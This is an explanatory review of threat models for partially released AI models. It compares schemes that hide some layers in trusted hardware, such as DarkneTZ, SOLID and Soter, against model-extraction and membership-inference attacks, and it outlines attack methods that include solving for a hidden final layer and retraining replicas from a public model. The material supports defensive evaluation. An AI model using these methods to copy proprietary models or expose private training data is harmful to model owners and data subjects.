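# Threat models for partially released AI models: what an adversary who holds the public layers can and cannot learn

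## Partially released models and the parts of a threat model

The developer of a partially released, or semi-open, AI model publishes some of its layers and keeps the others secret. Anyone can read, run and alter the public layers. The hidden layers stay on the developer's server or inside protected hardware on the customer's premises, and the complete model works only when both parts run together. Researchers have proposed this arrangement as a compromise between an online service, which gives customers only the model's outputs, and full publication, which a developer cannot reverse.

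How much protection a partial release gives depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a written description of what the attacker wants, what it can see, what it already knows and what resources it has. A claim such as "nobody can copy the hidden layers" has no definite meaning without a threat model.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network computes its answer in stages. A text or an image enters as a list of numbers, each stage turns one list into another, and the last list gives the answer. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define a layer as a linear operation followed by a non-linear one. Layer i computes

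f_i(a) = g_i(A_i a + B_i),

where a is the incoming vector, A_i is a matrix of weights, B_i is a vector of constants called biases, and g_i is a fixed non-linear function. Training sets the numbers in A_i and B_i, and people usually call both of them weights. The vectors that pass from layer to layer are activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay as training left them. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers, and an outsider can know all of it without knowing a single weight. The layers of a modern language model have more internal parts than this formula shows, but they divide into structure and learned weights in the same way.

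A model with L layers is then a chain, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, in which f_1 runs first. The last layer produces logits, one raw score for each possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the words or word fragments that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A service may return the logits, the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities), or only the top answer, known as a hard label.

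A developer releases a model in part by hiding some of its layers. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses I for the set of hidden layer numbers. The model is fully released if I is empty and fully hidden if I contains every layer. Boundary activations are the vectors that pass between public and hidden layers when the model runs.

### Five layouts

Hiding the last layers is the simplest choice. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studies a text classifier with a public encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of n numbers, and a private final layer f(x) = Ax + b, which turns that vector into scores. The encoder is BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The number of hidden layers varies widely between schemes. Among those that Huang and colleagues compare, DarkneTZ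 hides only the final layer of a language model, while SAP publishes the first six layers and hides the rest.

When the first layers are hidden, they take in the customer's text directly and turn it into vectors, which the public layers then process. Huang and colleagues' SOLID scheme uses this layout. Whoever runs the hidden layers receives the raw input, so a customer who wants to keep its data on its own machines can accept this layout only if the hidden layers also run there.

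When the secret layers are in the middle of the model, the customer's machine runs the public layers on both sides. It computes the vectors that enter the secret block and receives the vectors that leave it. An adversary who controls that machine can read both, and can also send in vectors that no real text would produce, unless something inside the block checks for them.

A developer can also train a small private add-on for a model that somebody else has published, in which case only the add-on is secret. In one of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' two scenarios, the encoder is frozen, meaning that training leaves its public weights unchanged, so the owner has to protect only the private classification layer.

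Obfuscated weights are an unusual case because the customer receives the layers' weights, but in scrambled form. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) lists several such designs alongside others that mask only the activations. In Soter, the owner multiplies a linear operation F by a secret number μ. An ordinary graphics processor computes μF(x), and protected hardware divides the result by μ. TransLinkGuard adds a random mask to the activations inside the protected hardware, then shuffles them by a secret permutation before they leave. In a threat model, the secret number or permutation belongs to the hidden part, because an adversary who learns it can unscramble the weights.

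### Where the hidden part runs, and why anyone would want this

A hidden layer can stay on the developer's server, behind a network connection. If it runs on the customer's machine instead, it needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of processor and memory. The device's owner is assumed to be unable to read the TEE's contents, even with full control of everything else on the machine. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) relies on TEEs for confidentiality and for verifiability, which is tamper-resistant evidence of what the TEE computed. DarkneTZ uses ARM TrustZone, a TEE common in phone processors.

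The assumption can fail. Jagielski and colleagues cite an earlier attack that recovered a network's weights by measuring the power a microprocessor drew while running it. This kind of leak is called a side channel, and a threat model for a TEE has to specify whether side channels are in scope.

Huang and colleagues reject putting the whole model inside a TEE because they consider the computing overhead prohibitive for large models. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, reports that a system called TEECHAT ran whole chat models in protected virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with negligible overhead above 30 billion parameters. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to hide only some layers when the model runs on a customer's own hardware than when it runs in a large cloud.

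Partial release is also meant to protect both the customer's data and the vendor's model. Huang and colleagues consider customers such as healthcare organisations, which want to fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own records but face strict rules against uploading sensitive data to an outside service. Publishing the whole model would meet their needs, but it would also let anyone copy it and let malicious users work around its safety mechanisms. Under partial release, the customer fine-tunes the public layers on its own computers, while the vendor withholds enough of the model, it hopes, to make theft and misuse difficult.

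### Partial release in practice

As of October 2026, no large developer appears to release a language model split in this way, and the layouts above come from research prototypes. The closest products are speech models whose developers withheld the component that would let users imitate a chosen person's voice.

Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* combines a small public language model with an acoustic tokenizer, which converts sound into compact vectors and back, and a component that generates the audio. Its model card lists "Removed acoustic tokenizer to avoid users creating embedding on their own" among its safeguards. An embedding here is the vector that would represent a new voice. The French research laboratory Kyutai (2025) released a speech model with hundreds of ready-made voices but withheld direct voice cloning to prevent abuse. Mistral AI published the weights of *Voxtral 4B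 TTS 2603* with 20 preset voices, but customers can add voices only through Mistral's platform, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, 2026) describes the full system, which can copy a voice from three seconds of audio and contains a codec that both encodes and decodes speech. The withheld piece is therefore presumably the encoding half.

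Unlike in the research layouts, an adversary may be unable to query the missing component of these releases. If the developer offers no service that runs it, the adversary has to train a substitute against the public parts. Mistral's platform does accept new voices, so a paying adversary has something to query.

Partial release differs from ordinary open-weight release. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (October 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, and closed-weight models as those that stay with the company that built them. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight models. Their developers have published every layer, so an adversary has no weights left to extract.

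### The fields of a threat model

A threat model starts with the adversary's goal, which determines what counts as success. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the adversary wants a working copy without paying for the original, from reconnaissance, where the adversary uses the copy for a later attack. That attack might be crafting inputs that fool the original, or membership inference, which means determining whether a given record was in the training data.

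A threat model also specifies what the adversary receives from each query. The same paper distinguishes five levels of increasing detail: the top label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the k highest-ranked labels, the scores of all labels, and the raw logits. For a partially released model, the threat model must also specify whether the adversary gets the boundary activations, a question that does not arise for an ordinary online service. Huang and colleagues assume that the adversary obtains the vectors leaving the hidden layers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues assume no such leak, but their adversary can compute the vectors entering the hidden layer by running the public encoder on its own queries. The result is exact if the encoder is frozen and approximate if the owner has fine-tuned it.

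Prior knowledge covers the architecture and any related public models. Most work on partial release assumes the adversary knows the architecture. The usual reason, given in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), is that the structure of current language models is largely standard and often public, so the value lies in the weights. That paper's design keeps all weights on the provider's cloud and runs the weight-free operations in a protected virtual machine. A public base model, meaning a published model that the owner fine-tuned to produce the secret one, can matter more than the architecture because it gives the adversary approximate weights to start from.

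The last group is the adversary's resources. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the query budget (the number of inputs the adversary may submit), computing power, time, suitable data and access to side channels. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) notes that adversaries are easy to rank by strength within one field, but often hard to rank across fields. For example, there is no general way to rank an adversary with more knowledge and fewer queries against one with less knowledge and more queries. A defence that holds against one of them may fail against the other.

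*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) defines model extraction with the parts of the threat model specified. The adversary knows the family of functions the secret model belongs to, may make at most q queries, and must then output a replica. The attack succeeds if the replica's error, on a measure fixed in advance, is at most ε. An adversary who succeeds with probability at least γ against every model in the family carries out an ε-extraction with complexity q and confidence γ.

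A linear regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so an adversary can make d + 1 independent queries, solve the resulting equations, and recover the model with ε = 0 and γ = 1. If the model is instead a linear classifier that returns only which side of a boundary the input falls on, the best practical method cited needs roughly 2d log(1/ε) queries, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The owner can make very different claims about these two linear models because their queries return different information.

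### Why "grey-box" says little

Security researchers often summarise a threat model as black-box, white-box or grey-box. A black-box adversary sees only outputs, a white-box adversary has all the weights, and a grey-box adversary has something in between, usually outputs and some internals. Every partial release falls between the two extremes, so "grey-box" is nearly useless on its own for describing one. Published usage is also inconsistent. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) uses "black-box" for an attack on a BERT-based service in which the attacker starts from the public BERT weights. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues give their adversary the same kind of head start and call it grey-box.

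| Work | Label | What the adversary knows beforehand | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* | black-box | weights of the public encoder | the service's outputs |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | grey-box | weights of the public encoder | logits or log-probabilities |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | grey-box | the architecture | the model's outputs |
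| Zhao and colleagues | grey-box | part of the structure or of the parameters | the model's outputs |
| Huang and colleagues | semi-open | the architecture and the public layers' weights | the complete model's outputs and the vectors leaving the hidden layers |

The label "grey-box" can hide a difference between two adversaries even within a single paper. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' equation-solving attack produced replicas that always agreed with the original when the encoder was frozen, but reached at most 82% agreement once the owner had fine-tuned the encoder.

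### Measures of success

Model extraction means building a replica of a secret model, or of a model's unreleased layers, from what the adversary can observe. Jagielski and colleagues order the possible results by difficulty. Task accuracy, the easiest to achieve, is the share of inputs on which the replica gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the original and the replica are each right 90% of the time but err on different inputs, they agree on only 80%. That may be enough for an adversary who wants a useful product, but one who wants to rehearse an attack on the original needs a replica that makes the same mistakes.

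A fidelity figure depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained replicas of a clothing-image classifier with the same starting weights and data order as the original. The replicas' fidelity was 93.7% on ordinary test images, 73.6% on images altered to cause errors, and 65.7% on random noise.

Functional equivalence is stricter because the replica must match the original on every possible input. Recovering the exact weights is the strictest goal, and for many networks it is impossible from inputs and outputs alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a network that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves every output unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights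 and biases.

Public layers can remove this protection. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that when the encoder is frozen and the service returns logits, n + 1 suitably independent queries determine A and b uniquely, because the public encoder fixes the coordinates of the hidden layer's input. If the service returns log-probabilities, a slight ambiguity remains. Adding the same vector to every row of A shifts all the logits equally, and softmax cancels the shift, so the adversary obtains a functionally equivalent layer but not the exact weights.

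### The two baselines

An adversary can learn from a model's answers even when every layer is hidden, so only part of what they learn from a partially released model is due to the release. To isolate that part, researchers compare the partial release with a baseline in which the same model is fully hidden and attacked with the same resources. Huang and colleagues define a distillation ratio R(I) as the replica's expected score divided by the original's when the layers in I are hidden. They look for the smallest I that keeps R(I) within a factor of 1 + ε of the fully hidden value, and set ε at 0.05. If a replica of the fully hidden model reaches 40% of the original's score, a partial release passes when its replica reaches 42% or less. The opposite reference point is the fully released model, which offers no protection against copying and shows how much customers could gain from fine-tuning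 if no layer were locked.

The ratio of a replica's score to the original's can overstate what the replica has learned, because guessing also earns points. On two-choice questions, a replica that has learned nothing still gets about half right, which gives a ratio of 62.5% if the original scores 80%. Huang and colleagues' ratios for the fully hidden Llama2-70B are close to that level on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning.

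The baseline also depends on the attack. A weak attack does poorly against both the partial release and the fully hidden model, so the small gap between them reflects the attacker's weakness. Huang and colleagues' adversary fills the hidden layers with random numbers before training. An adversary that started from a published model related to the secret one might do better against both, and the gap could widen or close.

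## The view that hiding a few well-chosen layers is enough

Supporters of this view hold that a developer can hide a small share of a model's layers and get nearly the protection of hiding them all, provided it picks the right ones. Hiding fewer layers leaves customers more to fine-tune and leaves fewer to run on protected hardware that is slow or short on memory. DarkneTZ hides the last layers and SOLID hides the first, mainly because they were designed to stop different attackers.

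### DarkneTZ hides the last layers

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) aims to protect image classifiers on phones and other small devices. A company trains the classifier on private data and ships it to the device. The adversary may be the device's owner, a malicious app or a compromised operating system, and it controls everything except the trusted execution environment (TEE). It tries to determine whether particular images were in the training data, an attack called membership inference.

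Mo and colleagues could not hide every layer because secure memory was too small. The trusted execution environment (TEE) on their main test board had 16 MiB, and on a smaller board an output layer for 1,000 classes took up 4 MiB by itself. They chose to hide the last layers because earlier research had found that these reveal the most about whether an example was in the training data. A network's first layers pick up general features, such as colours, while its last layers become specific to the task, such as recognising whose face is in a picture. The last layers also produce the confidence scores, and a classifier tends to be more confident about images it trained on.

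The device runs layers 1 to l in ordinary memory and passes the activations to the TEE, which decrypts layers l + 1 to L, runs them and returns the prediction. Accuracy stays the same, which Mo and colleagues count as an advantage over differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training and usually lowers accuracy.

The design was tested against a strong attack. The attacker trains a classifier to tell training images from others, using the model's outputs and the activations and gradients of every visible layer, and has half of the training data to learn from. On AlexNet, a small classifier trained on the CIFAR-100 image collection, 84.7% of the images that the attack labelled as training images really were. With the last layer hidden, the figure fell to 51.1%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. For the much deeper ResNet-110, it fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the last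 layer added about 3% to processor time. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference to the attack.

The CIFAR-100 models were highly vulnerable to membership inference. AlexNet classified 97.0% of its training images correctly but only 43.9% of new ones, a sign that it had memorised much of the training set. On a second image collection, the undefended attack never exceeded 56.7%, so there was little leakage for the defence to remove. Mo and colleagues measured only membership inference, and did not test whether an adversary could rebuild the hidden layer from the model's answers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' equation-solving attack recovers a final layer of this kind when the public part is frozen.

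### SOLID hides the first layers

Huang and colleagues designed SOLID to stop copying. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions* (2024) describes an early form of the scheme, called EX-Priv. Hiding one chosen layer of Llama2-7B under EX-Priv resisted extraction about as well as hiding all 32. Another version used the name SCARA, which still appears in a table of the final paper of October 2025.

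SOLID's adversary, who sees both the final output and the vectors that leave the hidden layers, fills the gap with randomly initialised layers of the same shape and trains them in one of three ways:

- FT-all trains the replacement layers and the public layers together on the complete model's outputs.
- FT-closed uses the same outputs but trains only the replacement layers.
- SEM leaves the public layers out and trains the replacement layers to reproduce the vectors that left the hidden ones.

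The standard attack uses 51,000 texts, half of them exam-style questions and half general instructions. Huang and colleagues then test the replica on 16 public benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability. The distillation ratios below are averages over these benchmarks under FT-all, and lower ratios mean better protection.

| Secret model | SOLID | SAP-DP | Fully hidden | Only the last layer hidden |
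|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% | 24.4% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

SAP, short for Split-and-Privatize, keeps every layer after the sixth with the vendor. Huang and colleagues added random noise to its logits to make SAP-DP, which hides 92.5% of Llama2-70B. They say SOLID hides 2.50% of the same model in their results table, but 1.25% in their text. The larger figure appears to be correct, because it corresponds to two of the model's 80 layers, and a run in the appendix with the first two layers hidden has the same scores as SOLID on every benchmark.

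FT-closed and SEM did no better against SOLID on Llama2-70B, with average ratios of 22.6% and 22.4%. They reached 78.1% and 77.4% when only the last layer was secret.

More data barely helped the adversary against SOLID either. Huang and colleagues increased the number of attack texts against Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000, adding multi-turn conversations, mathematics problems and answers from stronger models. The average ratio rose only from 25.3% to 25.8% under SOLID, but from 86.5% to 96.9% with only the last layer hidden.

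Customers lose little performance under SOLID. After fine-tuning, Llama2-70B scored 62.4% on mathematics problems and 44.0% on programming tasks, compared with 64.1% and 44.6% for a fully public version. A customer who could not fine-tune the model would have had 53.2% and 24.9%. Hiding the last two layers instead of the first two gave almost the same scores after fine-tuning, so a vendor can choose to hide the first two for security with almost no loss of usefulness.

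SOLID needs far more protected memory than DarkneTZ's devices offer. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights, which take up 400 MB at two bytes each. That is about 24 times the size of the TEE on the main board used in DarkneTZ.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support the choice of first layers with a theorem about a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The input is a matrix X with one row for each of n tokens (words or word fragments). Layer i computes

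φ_i(X) = X + S_i X, where S_i = softmax( X Q_i (X K_i)ᵀ / (√d_Q ‖X‖²) ).

Q_i and K_i are the layer's weights, and d_Q is the number of columns in each. Softmax makes each row of S_i sum to one, so each layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors to every token's vector. This is a simplified form of attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens. The model leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a real language model's weights.

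The argument follows one column of X through the layers and splits it into a shared part, which is the same for all tokens, and the differences between tokens. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, so adding the average doubles it. Averaging shrinks the differences to at most β times their size, where β is below 1 and depends on how large the weights are allowed to be, so adding the average multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, which is less than 2. If there is a shared part, it eventually becomes so much larger than the differences that every token has practically the same vector, and the model can no longer distinguish one word from another.

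Suppose now that the developer hides layer αL of an L-layer model, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The adversary has all the other layers exactly right and the hidden one wrong. The wrong layer introduces a shared part, and the roughly (1 − α)L layers after it double that part each time, which multiplies it by about 2^((1−α)L). Over the whole model the differences grow by at most (1 + β)^L. As L increases, the shared part wins if 2^(1−α) is greater than 1 + β, or equivalently if

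α < α* = log₂( 2 / (1 + β) ).

The transition layer is at α*L. If β were 0.5, α* would be about 0.415, which is around layer 33 in an 80-layer model. According to the theorem, almost any error in a hidden layer before the transition makes an infinitely deep replica collapse. If the hidden layer comes after the transition, there are weights and inputs for which the replica does not collapse, whatever the adversary substitutes for that layer.

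The intuition is reasonable, because an error made early passes through more layers than one made late. But the theorem covers one hidden layer in an infinitely deep, attention-only model, while SOLID hides one or two layers of models that have between 24 and 80. The theorem's "almost any" also allows exceptions, as long as they form a set of measure zero, meaning that weights drawn at random have zero probability of landing in it. A single point is such a set, so the exceptions can include the correct weights, which the adversary is training to find. The theorem does not show how close that training will get, and in a model of finite depth a good enough approximation causes only a small error.

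The proof by Huang and colleagues also has a gap, because it treats the doubling of the shared part as exact for all weights and inputs. The doubling is exact when S_i is symmetric, but attention usually isn't. For example, two tokens might have the values 1 and −1 in some column, with averages that use the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The shared part, which is the mean of the two values, is zero before the layer. The weighted averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and adding them to the original values gives 1.8 and −0.8. The shared part is now 0.5, whereas doubling would have left it at zero.

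If the doubling were always exact, the theorem would have a different problem, because the original model's own shared part would also double in every layer and the original would collapse too. On the rare inputs that have no shared part, a wrong hidden layer could not create one, so the replica would collapse on exactly the same inputs as the original. The case for hiding the first layers therefore has to rest on the experiments.

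### How SOLID picks the number of layers

In the experiments, the replica's performance depended heavily on which layer was hidden. Huang and colleagues hid single layers of Llama2-7B, one at a time, and ran FT-all against each version. The table below gives some of the results, with layers numbered from 0. The ratio is the replica's average score divided by the original's average score. The earlier table shows the average of the separate ratios, which is lower.

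| Hidden layer of Llama2-7B | Replica's score relative to the original's | Distillation difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% | 11.11 |
| 14 | 31.9% | 11.11 |
| 16 | 36.9% | 10.42 |
| 20 | 51.0% | 8.86 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 6.14 |
| 30 | 86.2% | 3.06 |
| all | 31.4% | 11.19 |

In Llama2-7B, hiding layers protects the model equally well anywhere in the first half, and protection then declines steadily as the hidden layers move later. The reported transition in Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, is at layer 24. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, two smaller models from Microsoft, only hiding the first pair of layers protects the model well, so a vendor that applied Llama2-7B's transition point to Phi-2 would hide the wrong layers.

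Simulating an attack on every possible choice of hidden layers would take a lot of computation, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty. This is the model's average prediction error, or loss, when the hidden layers are filled with random weights and before any attack training. SOLID starts by hiding the first layer and adds the next ones until the loss is close to that of the fully hidden model. For Llama2-7B, one layer is enough, since hiding it gives a loss of 11.11, within 1% of the fully hidden model's 11.19. Both losses are worse than the roughly 10.4 that a model would get by rating all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary as equally likely.

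The amount hidden matters too. When Huang and colleagues hid only one small weight matrix in the first layer of Llama2-7B, the adversary recovered 85% of the original's ability. Hiding the whole layer reduced this to 22%. In Mistral-7B, hiding about 100 million weights, less than one layer, was enough. Mathematical ability was the easiest to protect. It disappeared from the Llama2-7B replica once the vendor hid 1% of the weights, whereas common-sense reasoning disappeared only at 3%.

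In the larger models, distillation difficulty correlates strongly with the outcome of the attacks. The correlation is −0.98 for Llama2-7B and −0.92 or stronger for Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Much of this comes from the contrast between early and late layers, and the score is less reliable for comparing layers of similar difficulty. In Llama2-7B, for example, layer 16 had a slightly higher difficulty than one early layer (10.42 versus 10.31) but was easier to replace, with a ratio of 36.9% versus 30.4%.

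The method fails on OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million weights. The correlation is only −0.33, hiding layers in the middle gives the best protection, and SOLID cannot find the smallest set of layers to hide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the test as a check on shallow models. But OPT-350M has 24 layers, the same number as Phi-1.5, for which the score works, so depth alone does not explain the failure. A vendor with a new architecture would have to run the simulated attacks to find out whether it can trust the score.

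### Replicas that only guess

Although the average ratio is near 22%, the raw scores show that the adversary recovered nothing measurable. On the two-choice tests PIQA and Winogrande, the replica of Llama2-70B under SOLID scored 50.5% and 51.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On three four-choice tests, where guessing would get 25%, it scored 25.6%, 25.8% and 23.2%. It solved no programming tasks, answered no factual questions and got 0.01% on the mathematics test.

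Guessing would have produced about the same averages. If an adversary guessed on every multiple-choice question and failed everything else, dividing its expected scores by the original models' scores, as reported by Huang and colleagues, would give average ratios of 23.0% for Llama2-70B, 25.7% for Llama2-7B and 23.3% for Mistral-7B. SOLID's ratios for these models are 21.9%, 25.3% and 22.5%, and those of the fully hidden versions are no higher. Even after training on 500,000 texts, the replica of Llama2-7B reached only 25.8%, about the same as guessing.

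Some replicas probably gave the same answer to every question. The replicas of Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B under SAP-DP both scored exactly 37.83% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The replicas of the fully hidden Phi-2 and Phi-1.5 both scored exactly 22.95% on MMLU, a test of four-choice exam questions. Two models with different weights would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place unless each gave the same answer throughout.

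These results favour SOLID up to a point. The adversary held 78 of Llama2-70B's 80 layers with their exact weights, and three kinds of training failed to make them usable. Hiding the last two layers left the adversary with an average ratio of 74.9%, while hiding the first two damaged the replica far more. The replicas made with the last layers hidden scored well above chance, so the finding that hiding those layers fails to stop copying is also well supported.

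The claim that SOLID protects as well as full hiding is weaker, because in both cases the replica scores at the floor of the benchmarks, where a real difference would not show. If the public layers gave the adversary a head start that fell just short of producing correct answers, the replica would still score no better than guessing. A measure such as the replica's loss on ordinary text could reveal this partial progress, because it improves before a model starts to answer questions correctly.

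### A stronger attack on the fully hidden model

The fully hidden baseline is at chance level because the adversary has far too little data to train the model from scratch. The adversary starts with 70 billion random weights and trains them on 51,000 texts of at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 26 million tokens in total. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, more than 75,000 times as many. No other choice of which layers to hide could leave the adversary much worse off.

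A real thief would start from a published model, as the attacker in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* did. In the scores Huang and colleagues report for their original models, Mistral-7B averages about 102% of Llama2-70B's scores on the same benchmarks, so someone who wanted a substitute for Llama2-70B could download Mistral-7B and send no queries. Llama2-7B would give roughly 82%, which is more than the 77.9% that the adversary obtained by attacking the last-layer scheme.

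These figures show a problem with the distillation ratio as well as with the baseline. The ratio rises with a replica's general competence, whatever the source, and half of the attack texts are practice questions in the style of MMLU. With only the last layer hidden, the replica of Llama2-7B reached 110% of the original's MMLU score, so it had presumably learned from the questions as well as from the original. If the baseline attacker could submit Mistral-7B, SOLID's 5% tolerance would put the limit for Llama2-70B at about 107%, and hiding only the last layer would pass.

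A vendor would learn more by measuring how much the adversary gains over the best public model it could have used instead. Fidelity would serve this purpose, since an unrelated model does not reproduce the secret model's particular mistakes. Huang and colleagues name fidelity as one of the adversary's aims, but the benchmark scores behind their ratios compare the replica's answers with the correct answers, not with the original model's.

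Assuming that an adversary starts from random weights is fair for a vendor whose secret model has no published relative and is much better at hard tasks than any public model. The experiments had to use published models as stand-ins for secret ones, so an adversary in that setting could have downloaded the original. If a vendor's model began as a fine-tuned public one, the assumption understates what the adversary knows. Because of this objection, other researchers keep private information out of the public layers from the start.

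The same doubt applies to the attacks on SOLID. All three start with random weights for the hidden layers, although the adversary could start with the first layers of a related public model or with copies of the adjacent public layers. SEM has the most room for improvement, because its adversary sees the exact vector that leaves the hidden layers for every token. An adversary who chose texts to isolate one part of a layer at a time might learn more from those vectors than one who trains on general instructions. Huang and colleagues' tests with up to 500,000 texts do not rule this out, since they add data without changing the starting point or the method.

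## The view that private information must be kept out of the public layers from the start

A developer who fine-tunes a published model on private data usually changes every weight in it. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue that hiding a few layers afterwards is too late, because the public layers were also trained on the private data. They call this approach "training before partition". In their alternative, "partition before training", the developer first chooses which layers will be public, takes those layers from a model that anyone can download, and trains only the hidden layers on the private data.

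DarkneTZ and SOLID both start with a trained model and then look for the layers that matter most. If Zhang and colleagues are right, hiding any small set of layers may not be enough once the adversary can replace the missing layers with those of a public model.

### An adversary who starts from a public model

The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' threat model owns the device that runs the model. It wants a working copy of the model, which it then uses for membership inference. It can read the weights of every public layer, but it gets only hard labels from the complete model. To support this assumption, Zhang and colleagues checked 24 widely downloaded Android apps that run models on the phone, three for each of eight tasks such as face recognition and speech recognition. All 24 showed the user a label without a confidence score.

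The adversary may query the complete model, but the number of queries must stay below 1% of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, an image dataset with 50,000 training images, the limit is fewer than 500 queries. The adversary can also download public pre-trained models and work out the secret model's architecture, or an equivalent one, from the public layers and the complete model's answers. Side-channel attacks on the TEE are out of scope.

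This adversary sees only hard labels, which makes it weaker than some of the schemes would allow. If a scheme hides only the first layers, the last ones run on the owner's graphics processor, where the owner could presumably read the raw scores. The attack uses neither these scores nor the boundary activations, so a real adversary might do better.

The attack has three phases:

1. The adversary downloads a public model with the same architecture and overwrites its layers with the exposed layers of the secret model. Where the secret model's layers are hidden, the public model's weights stay in place.
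2. It sends inputs to the complete model, collects the labels and trains the replica on them. For this phase Zhang and colleagues used the code of Knockoff Nets, a method that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019 for copying image classifiers from their answers alone.
3. It runs membership inference on the replica. The original gives no confidence scores, but the replica does, and a replica that contains many of the original's weights tends to be more confident about the same training images. The adversary trains a second, small classifier to tell members from non-members by these scores.

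This adversary differs most in its first phase from the one that Huang and colleagues used against SOLID, which filled the hidden layers with random numbers. Zhang and colleagues also gave the public model to the adversary that attacks the fully hidden baseline. Their two adversaries therefore differ only in whether they hold the exposed layers, so any gap between their results comes from what those layers contain.

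### Five ways of choosing what to hide

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 published designs that split a network between a TEE and a graphics processor. They excluded five, for reasons such as not trying to prevent copying or needing two TEEs. They sorted the other ten into five groups by what the designs hide: the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, randomly chosen layers in between, or the non-linear steps. They then attacked one design from each group, set up as its designers recommended. Their main results cover three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each tested on four image datasets, for a total of 12 cases.

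The table gives the average results as multiples of the fully hidden baseline, so 1.00 would mean the public layers did not help the adversary. The last column is the replica's accuracy in one of the 12 cases.

| Scheme | What it hides | Copying: replica's accuracy | Membership inference: accuracy | Replica of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× | 95.9% |
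| DarkneTZ | the last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× | 87.6% |
| Serdab | the first four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× | 93.9% |
| Magnitude | the 1% of weights furthest from zero | 3.91× | 1.25× | 89.9% |
| Soter | a random 20% of layers; multiplies the rest by a secret number | 3.76× | 1.16× | 92.6% |
| ShadowNet | the non-linear steps; scrambles the public weights | 4.28× | 1.39× | 91.6% |
| Fully hidden | everything | 1.00× | 1.00× | 19.9% |

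The paper's introduction gives narrower ranges of 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline for copying, compared with 4.24 times when every layer is exposed, and 1.16 to 1.28 times for membership inference, compared with 1.36. These ranges leave out Serdab and ShadowNet, the two schemes that did worst in the paper's results. By either set of figures, hiding a small part of the model weakened the attacks only a little. Against ShadowNet, the adversary used the public model to undo the scrambling and did as well as if nothing had been hidden.

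The multiples are hard to compare because the baselines differ. On UTKFace, a collection of faces that the classifier sorts into four racial categories, the baseline replica scores between 45% and 49%, so no attack can reach much more than twice the baseline. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the baseline is between 11% and 15%, so multiples above five are possible. For membership inference the baseline is 50%, so 1.39 times means the adversary was right about 70% of the time, and 1.16 times means 58%.

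The baseline for copying is also low for an adversary who starts from a pre-trained network. A better attack on the fully hidden model would shrink every multiple in the table, but it would not change the accuracy of the replicas, which in most cases came close to the original's.

These results contradict DarkneTZ's more directly than they contradict SOLID's. Mo and colleagues found that hiding AlexNet's last layer reduced membership inference on CIFAR-100 almost to the level of random guessing. On the same model and dataset, with the same layer hidden, Zhang and colleagues' attack was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% when nothing was hidden. The two papers measure success differently, but the gap is probably mainly because the newer adversary builds a new last layer and reads confidence scores from it.

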